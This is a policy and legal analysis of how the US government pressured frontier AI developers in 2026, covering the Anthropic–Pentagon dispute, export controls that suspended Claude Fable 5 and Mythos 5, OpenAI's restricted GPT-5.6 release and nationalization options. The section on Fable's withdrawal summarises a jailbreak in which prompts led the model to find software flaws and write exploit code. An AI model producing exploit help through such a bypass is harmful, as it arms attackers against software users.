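American officials may criticise a company, even harshly, and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use official power to suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its support for gun rights. It said she had offered in one meeting to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may not punish or suppress speech by threatening third parties, so it made no difference that the alleged pressure fell on the association's insurers and banks.

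The decision matters for frontier AI because much of the pressure on a developer could take this form. For example, an official might hint to a cloud provider that Washington officials disapprove of a developer it serves, without giving the developer an order it could challenge in court.

Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. She then applied the ordinary test for retaliation. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company shows all three, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

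This resembles the counterfactual test but concerns the government's motive instead of its means. A government that had enough power to punish a company without any privileged information may still lose in court because it used that power to punish speech.

The government argued that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused quietly. This has some force, because the government had not demanded silence in its ultimatum of 24 February, only a signature, and Amodei gave his refusal and his public criticism in the same statement. Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and the record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also said in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed, which implied that accepting the clause would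 not have removed the supposed danger.

If the government described its motive accurately, the free-speech claim would be weaker. The threat would still have been coercive, because the Pentagon would have used a security label to win a contract term it had failed to negotiate.

Lin did not have to decide whether a company's restrictions on its model are protected speech. *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies, argued that they are. Without such a rule, a developer that refuses privately may have less protection than one that refuses publicly.

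Courts also give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a buyer. If it ends a contract because of something the contractor said, they weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and had tried to make an example of Anthropic for other companies. She added that the government would have lost under either test. But these claims depend on evidence of motive, and here the president and the Secretary had posted their motives on social media. The claims would be harder to prove against officials who kept their motives private.

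### Did privileged information make a difference?

Officials knew Claude well as customers. They had used it for two years, and before approving each new version, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks. This experience probably made the Defense Production Act threat more attractive, because officials knew Claude was useful enough to be worth compelling the company to supply it. But a private company that had used Claude for as long would also have known how good it was.

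The government had also learned about Anthropic by vetting it for classified work, and CAISI had an agreement to examine the company's models before release. The judgment mentions no CAISI finding among the reasons for the designation. Besides Michael's memorandum, the file contained press coverage and a contractor's background report that, according to Lin, offered no evidence of the supposed risks.

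Official vetting and testing helped Anthropic. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March, and Lin cited its past clearances and tests in rejecting the claim that hidden faults made Claude unusually dangerous. She concluded that the designation was based on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. Better-informed officials might still have punished the company, but they could not have used this excuse.

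The timing also suggests that early knowledge of new models did not drive the punishment. Executive Order 14409, with its classified tests and early access, came three months later. In April, Anthropic announced limited access to Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, after briefing senior officials on it. By mid-April, the company and the White House were discussing how to work together. Knowledge of the new model seems to have given officials a reason to repair the relationship.

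The government could therefore have done everything it did to Anthropic without privileged information, and ending CAISI's testing programme would not have prevented it. The dispute is better evidence that some officials will punish a developer when they have the means, and that courts can take months to stop them and may disagree about whether to do so. Both points are relevant to what might happen if officials had privileged information they wanted to use.

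### NSPM-11 turns the dispute into policy

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed a memorandum that gives national security agencies a general rule for such disputes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system the agencies depend on, disable it, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies even to contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor.

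Agencies can end a contract "for default", which blames the supplier, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report them to two of the president's assistants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* noted that observers largely saw the termination rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

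A published rule for all suppliers is better than a social media post about one of them, because developers know the terms before they bid and the rule applies only to the government's own contracts, not to a company's dealings with everyone else. An army can also reasonably insist that its suppliers be unable to switch off its equipment.

The rule is vague. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct, and its policies range from making AI "steerable" to keeping out "ideological bias". It also does not say whether a contractual ban on one use counts as a power to block the system when, as with Claude, the supplier has no technical means of enforcing the ban. An official who wants to punish a critic could interpret the rule strictly for that company and grant its rival an exception, which the rival would then need to renew within a year. Privileged information could be more useful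 for this than it was in February. For example, if confidential tests showed that a model often refused military tasks, an agency could cite the refusals as a pattern, and outsiders might have no way to check whether competing models refused as often.

### Three ways to make a voluntary review compulsory

The June executive order says that developers need not submit their models for review. Tillipman argued that the government can still make them do so through its purchasing decisions, and described three ways this could happen.

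Congress could write the requirement into procurement law. It did something similar in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that is accessible to disabled people. Companies had to document that their products complied, and other buyers began asking for the same documents. Many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions, so accessible products reached the commercial market without Congress having to regulate it directly.

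The president could act without Congress by issuing an order that budget officials and agencies turn into contract rules. This has already happened with the administration's policy against "woke AI". The Department of Energy now treats compliance as material to winning a contract and getting paid, and its clause binds subcontractors at every level. Voluntary schemes can also become requirements. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to the government, and was later written into statute.

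A single agency could also do it quietly, without a new rule, by awarding extra points to bidders whose models had gone through the review or by counting participation as evidence that a company manages its risks well. Tillipman thought such an advantage may at first be more powerful than a formal requirement, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate. Once most bidders take part, officials can make participation a minimum condition with little resistance.

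The pressure can also reach developers that never sell to the government. A consulting firm that sells the government a service built on another company's model must certify that the whole service meets the contract, and it may face fraud claims if that certification is false. It will therefore demand the same assurances from the developer.

Within days of the June order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Tillipman attributed this partly to procurement, since every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But companies also had innocent reasons to cooperate, such as a chance to help write the framework's terms and the hope of avoiding a compulsory law. Contractors also have some power to resist. Industry objections narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme and delayed it for years.

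None of this is necessarily misuse. Most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, and a buyer that asks for an expert review before putting one on its networks is using the review as intended.

Misuse would be hard to challenge, however, because the designation of covered models depends on classified tests. A losing bidder can challenge a contract's published terms or the way officials scored its bid, but, as Tillipman observed, it may not be able to challenge the secret benchmark behind them. In the California case, by contrast, Anthropic could answer the memorandum line by line because the government filed its entire record on the public docket. Under the precedents Lin applied, officials must normally show a company the unclassified material they rely on before labeling it a security risk. If the decisive evidence is a classified test score, that rule may give the company very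 little to answer.

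## Deciding which models may be released

Anthropic lost government business because of the Pentagon's measures, but it could still sell Claude to most of the world. Control over releases can affect more of a developer's business, because a developer that cannot release its newest model cannot sell it to anyone. A government that knows in advance what a model can do and when it will launch can also act before anyone starts using it.

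Officials may find it easier to block a model before its launch than to withdraw it afterwards. When they withdraw a model that is already on sale, its users complain and may sue, and outsiders who have tried it can judge whether the danger is real. Before launch, the model has no users, and often only the developer and a few officials know what it can do, so an informal request for delay may be enough. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models that had already launched and asked OpenAI to hold back one that had not.

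### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defence programme. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and was protected by classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous hacking help. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

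Amazon researchers then found a narrower one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. Bove (2026), citing Politico, wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration says the company failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

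At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

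On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove said the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

### The export control letter

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Officials often send such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls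 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that covers exports at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The department stretched both. It had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one, and Congress was still considering a bill to add that power. The department also applied a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown nevertheless thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the underlying fear a factual basis. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic complied within hours,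 so the order took the models off the market even though its legal basis was doubtful.

S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Consulting them would have slowed the response to a real emergency, but one of them might have asked whether the order had to cover Canadians.

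### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests too. It also made four promises to the government:

- Officials would get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They could test the safeguards too, with help from Anthropic's staff.
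- The company would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it.
- It would create teams to work with the government on AI security and provide computing power for official tests and research.
- It would help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued existing work, but the classifier alone dealt with the weakness that had prompted the order, and the promises went well beyond it. Lutnick also kept some control. In his letter of 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". When the controls ended, he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

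The government used power it already had to get more information, as conquering powers did when they mapped their colonies. It can now expect to learn more about Anthropic's future models than it could before the dispute.

### Did government testing cause the shutdown?

The information that set off the order reportedly came from a private company. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that does such evaluations.

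A tip may have started the affair, and officials may then have used what they knew from testing to decide how worried to be. But the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the launch went ahead. The government acted three days later, in response to a report that Amazon could have made whether or not CAISI existed. Officials would also still have had the export law without the testing programme. The June shutdown is therefore mainly an example of existing legal power, and stopping government testing would probably not have prevented it.

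Better information might have led to a milder order. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Government testers could have made the same comparison before Lutnick signed the letter.

Officials might reply that they were worried about Fable's safeguards, not those particular flaws. The safeguards restrict access to the much greater abilities of Mythos, and a small gap in them might have let someone reach those abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them. The case for the order depends largely on how likely it seemed on 12 June that somebody would widen the gap.

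### OpenAI's limited release

Early knowledge mattered more in OpenAI's case. The company showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before launch. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, described it as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

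Officials thought GPT-5.6 was on a par with Anthropic's restricted models, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied with the White House's request and released only a limited preview on 26 June, but argued that such restrictions should not become the default because keeping advanced tools from defenders leaves critical infrastructure more exposed. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

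If officials had first heard of GPT-5.6 on launch day, they could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received, but they would have had to take the model away from people already using it, under a legal theory that no court had approved. Because they knew about it in advance, they could simply ask OpenAI to cooperate. Early information made control easier and less public, although the request surely carried more weight because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down Anthropic's best models.

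### Security measure or leverage?

Officials had good reasons to worry in June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and foreign intelligence services would want such a tool. If the company had refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily, officials who thought the danger urgent had little choice but to order the withdrawal. The controls lasted 18 days and ended with a specific repair.

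The administration also held back GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the GPT-5.6 request that Anthropic had not been singled out. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

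But the order fitted the problem badly. A fear of Chinese or Russian spies does not explain a ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to repair the safeguards. Concern about the flaws Fable had found does not explain the order either, since weaker models that could find them stayed on sale. Anthropic was also easy to pressure. It was fighting the Pentagon in two courts and had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Bove thought open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing. Just Security reported speculation that the Pentagon dispute explained the choice of target, and said the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was and what a company must do to remove it.

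The action seems more likely to have been a hasty security measure than a planned punishment. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to restore both models so soon, and the White House had been trying to repair the relationship since April.

A government can, however, gain leverage without planning to. While the models were offline, any request for early access, staff or computing power came from a government that could allow the models back online. The promises Anthropic announced all concern AI security, which is fairly close to the stated purpose of the controls. But the negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for anything else.

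### A framework that only participants can read

In August the administration replaced these improvised arrangements with a written framework, which it kept secret. The framework was supposed to set rules on confidentiality, security and permitted use while the government has a company's model, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Those rules are the closest thing in the federal system to a use limitation. The June order classified the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. But only companies in the process would see the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

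If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, but publishing the limits on what officials may do with a company's information would not help anyone cheat. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real risks, but warned that customers who cannot predict the next restriction may turn to Chinese models. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese lab on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June shutdown. The rise may have had other causes. The senators asked how a developer could contest a decision, and what the legal basis was for any changes to a model that officials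 requested, even informally, under the threat of export controls.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on 1 September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish it. The government first produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October, it withheld every document it had found in response to a narrower version of the request. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

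Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the withheld records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI labs dated from 25 June to 17 September. The messages name the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing customers about five weeks before the framework was finished, and they continued afterwards. The government says it must protect the names because they come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. Its power over releases has given it commercial information that developers normally guard closely.

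These records cannot show whether officials cleared later models in the same way. Other events in the autumn suggest that the White House was tightening its control. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers while it made sure American systems were secure, according to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things that nobody outside the process knew, including whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

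Jay Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, is to temporarily lead the Office of the National Cyber Director, which received the customer lists, while the nominee seeks Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). He would then oversee both the intelligence agencies and the clearance of early users.

### Secret test results

If CAISI published its findings, outsiders could see whether release decisions followed the evidence. The halt reported in June seemed partial at first, but by November the office had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees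 might alter or mute the findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and a larger budget than its current $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

In the Fable dispute, both sides appealed to CAISI's expertise. Kessler pointed to CAISI when lawmakers asked who had assessed the risk. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weak spot. But if Anthropic is right, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards over which the Commerce Secretary had just restricted the model. Without a published assessment, the public can't check either side's account.

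CAISI could settle this by saying how serious the weakness was and whether competing models had it too, without publishing a working jailbreak. That would also help other researchers test models, which was one reason the Office of Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together, though none of them alone, amount to a licensing regime, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Kessler supplied some of the best evidence for this view when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary process.

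The order still formally disclaims any licensing requirement, though, and a developer that releases a new model without asking permission breaks no published rule. The table compares the current arrangement with an ordinary licensing law.

| Feature | Ordinary licensing law | Covered frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Set by statute | None, but officials have pointed to export controls as a possible consequence |
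| Standard | Published | Classified threshold; unpublished framework |
| Waiting time | Often limited by law | Up to 30 days of early government access under the order; GPT-5.6 spent about 12 days in limited preview |
| Reasons for a restriction | Usually given in writing | No details in the letter to Anthropic |
| Appeal | To a tribunal or court | No published procedure |

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government has, since June, treated the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Applying the term to every new model would be an exaggeration, because the order covers only those with advanced cyber capabilities.

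A licensing law might protect developers better than this informal version does. The Commerce Department could also publish the technical features that concern it, as Mayer Brown suggested, so every company would know in advance what might trigger a control.

The Center's worst fear is that a president could secretly make a model's approval conditional on changes to what it tells users. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But a developer that received such a demand would have good reason to keep quiet, because the same officials would decide when its next model could go on sale.

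## Taking control or ownership of AI companies

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, although it owned no part of the company. A government that wants more control can put its own people inside a developer, buy shares in it, order it to supply a product, or take it over. Each option requires different knowledge, and testing programmes provide only some of it.

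### From reporting duties to seizure

Soft nationalization means growing government control of private AI companies without full ownership. The theory is that a state seldom needs to own a developer. It can impose reporting duties, restrict the developer's customers, vet its staff or ask for a seat on its board, adding these controls one at a time as its worries grow. Full nationalization would be much harder. Google, for example, builds its models inside a corporation worth trillions of dollars, so the government would have to separate the AI work from the rest of the business or buy all of it.

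One objection is that this theory treats AI like an ordinary industry. If leaders believed that a model could decide a war or escape human control, they might take over its developer despite the price and the lawsuits. That may be true in an extreme crisis, but even frightened leaders would have to consider what ownership would add to the controls they already had. So far, government control has grown gradually. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three American stages: visibility, then conditional permission to release models, then "operational integration" with defence and intelligence work. It says outright nationalization is likely only if these fail or a crisis intervenes, and that the United States is not close to it.

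The table shows what officials would need to know at each step.

| Step | What officials must know | Does oversight tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on releases and customers | What a model can do, when it will launch and who wants it | Largely, through testing and early access |
| Equity stake | What the company is worth and what it will sell next | Partly. Tests reveal coming models, but not the accounts |
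| Compelled supply | Which product the state needs, and whether the company can provide it | Largely, through testing and the state's own use |
| Taking a model's weights | Where the copies are, who can unlock them and what software runs them | No |
| Taking over the company | Which researchers, methods, data and chips matter | Very little |

Testing helps officials decide when to take over an AI company much more than how to do it. The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model crossing a dangerous threshold, for example in hacking or biology; a loss of visibility, such as officials learning too late about a major training run; military dependence on the models; and a geopolitical shock. Testing can reveal the first, which could help officials who already want a takeover choose their moment. But government visibility could also give officials who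 are merely nervous less reason to attempt one.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy and have it develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". According to the Cairo Review, a later draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn uses the same phrase. A developer that handed over its model under such a law would be giving the government evidence for deciding whether to nationalise the company.

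### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is the most obvious American law for compelling a developer to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. Biden's 2023 reporting rules relied on the Act, so the government can also use it to obtain information.

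The Defense Production Act does not let the president confiscate a company. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Most of the Act's other powers are temporary too. They lapsed in October and November 2025 and were due to lapse again on 30 September 2026, until the U.S. Congress moved the date to 11 December. The president signed the extension on 2 September as part of a stopgap budget, whose passage GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that a few sections never expire. Title I's main power, which is to compel priority contracts, will end on 11 December unless Congress acts again.

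A House bill would extend the Act by five years and narrow it. The president can currently use Title I when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", subject to findings that the material is scarce and essential. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart in August. The new condition might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

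Nobody knows whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, so a developer could argue that it sells only the restricted version. Privileged information could weaken that defence. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards, and officials who had tested one would know that it existed and how well it worked. The developer could still reply that lending a model for safety testing is different from selling it to the military.

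### Seizure by emergency order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman tried to prevent a steel strike by ordering Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no such power. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for doing so.

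Courts usually assess a president's power to act using the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI developer today would probably be in one of the two weaker positions, because Congress has let the requisition power lapse and has not replaced it with a comparable general power.

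Other laws fill only part of the gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but it is a poor basis for taking over an American company. The Military Selective Service Act allows the president to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order to supply the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision for physical goods bought exclusively for military use, and a court would have to decide whether it covers a data centre or a model that millions of civilians also use.

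If a seizure were lawful, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", which usually means market value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gave the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. Buying the whole company would cost about two-fifths of what the federal government spends in a year. A temporary takeover would cost less, though the government would still owe the owners for the use of their property.

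These protections may come too late for a developer. The Supreme Court decided the steel case within two months of the seizure, and the companies got their mills back. If officials copied a model's weights during a similar seizure, a court could order them to delete the copies, but the company would struggle to prove that they had deleted every one.

A classified test result could help persuade Congress to grant the president a legal power it had withheld, or make judges hesitate before undoing an emergency order, but it would not give the president that power by itself. The two D.C. Circuit judges who upheld Anthropic's designation were reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon about the risks of AI, even though the government had filed no secret evidence of a dangerous capability in that case.

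### When the state sees an invention first

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm the country, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of their work.

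The Patent Office had 6,057 secrecy orders in force in autumn 2022, up from 5,135 in 2010, according to figures it released to the Federation of American Scientists. Some cover inventions that the government paid for, so not all of them suppress private work. But in 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of Seattle inventors. Davida and the Seattle group went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

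This precedent passes the counterfactual test, because officials usually learn what to suppress from the patent application itself. But AI developers can easily avoid the 1951 Act, because they do not have to apply for patents and can protect their weights and training methods by keeping them secret. If they had to submit models for testing, they would lose that option, and if Congress also gave the government power to forbid release, the result would closely resemble the Act.

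The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further, giving the government ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. Congress allowed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of their fuel ten years later. The Act still treats information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or energy must report it within 180 days or describe it in a patent application. Nobody can patent an invention useful only in atomic weapons.

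Even this law could not keep an idea secret once others had found it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information.

No equivalent of the atomic secrecy law covers AI, and such a law would be harder to enforce. The government built the first atomic bombs, so it started with most of the knowledge and the people. Private companies built frontier AI, thousands of their employees understand parts of it, and Chinese developers publish their weights. Under ordinary classification rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot simply declare a developer's own research secret, but they can classify their tests of its model. The developer's security-cleared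 staff might then know what officials had found but be unable to tell their colleagues.

### Washington as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly by converting grants it had promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. About two weeks earlier, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over alleged ties to China. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its leverage came from money it had not yet paid, so it did not need secret information about Intel.

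The deal became a model for other industries. By June 2026 the federal government held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On 5 June Trump said the government might also take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake well before that. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in early July that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake and hoped other developers would do the same, to share AI's gains with the public. The talks were at a very early stage. The Intel deal used CHIPS Act money, but Axios thought that stakes in AI developers would probably need an act of Congress.

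A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. The government would gain voting rights and board seats, according to The Decoder. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Paying that to about 340 million people would take nearly 5 percent of the fund's value each year. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so for now the fund would depend on rising share prices or future profits.

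*Youngstown* would not block the transfer, because Congress would be authorising it. The companies would more likely argue that a tax they can pay only by handing over half their stock is a taking without compensation.

The proposals divided Trump's side. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argued more broadly against both full ownership and smaller stakes. He wrote that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas deserved support, and that broad taxes or general regulations could address the same concerns with less damage to competition. Thierer's alternatives work well for people who want a share of the profits, since a tax can collect it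 without giving officials a vote, but less well for people who want the public to have a say in what the companies build.

A stake also changes the incentives of a government that decides whether models can be released. If it owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would lose money by delaying an OpenAI model, and it might know about a competitor's launch before other investors did. Equal stakes in every large developer would remove the reason to favor one of them, but the government would still have a reason to regulate them all leniently and protect them from smaller rivals. Holding the stakes through an independent fund with no access to test results would reduce this conflict of interest. The fund would also have to give up any board seat, because directors see budgets, security reports and future plans that no testing agreement covers.

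So far, the debate over government ownership of AI companies has not depended on privileged information. Supporters of ownership cite fears about jobs, the companies' enormous value and the developers' own public warnings.

### How Beijing steers its developers

China's government has stronger powers over its AI companies but has mostly chosen not to own them. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". Officials can direct a company through security reviews, model registration, access to computing power and government purchases. State-owned enterprises can also draw it into national projects, and the Communist Party has its own channels into private firms.

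The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it brings. In 2021 an entity backed by the Chinese government bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's stake in Intel is ten times as large but came without a board seat.

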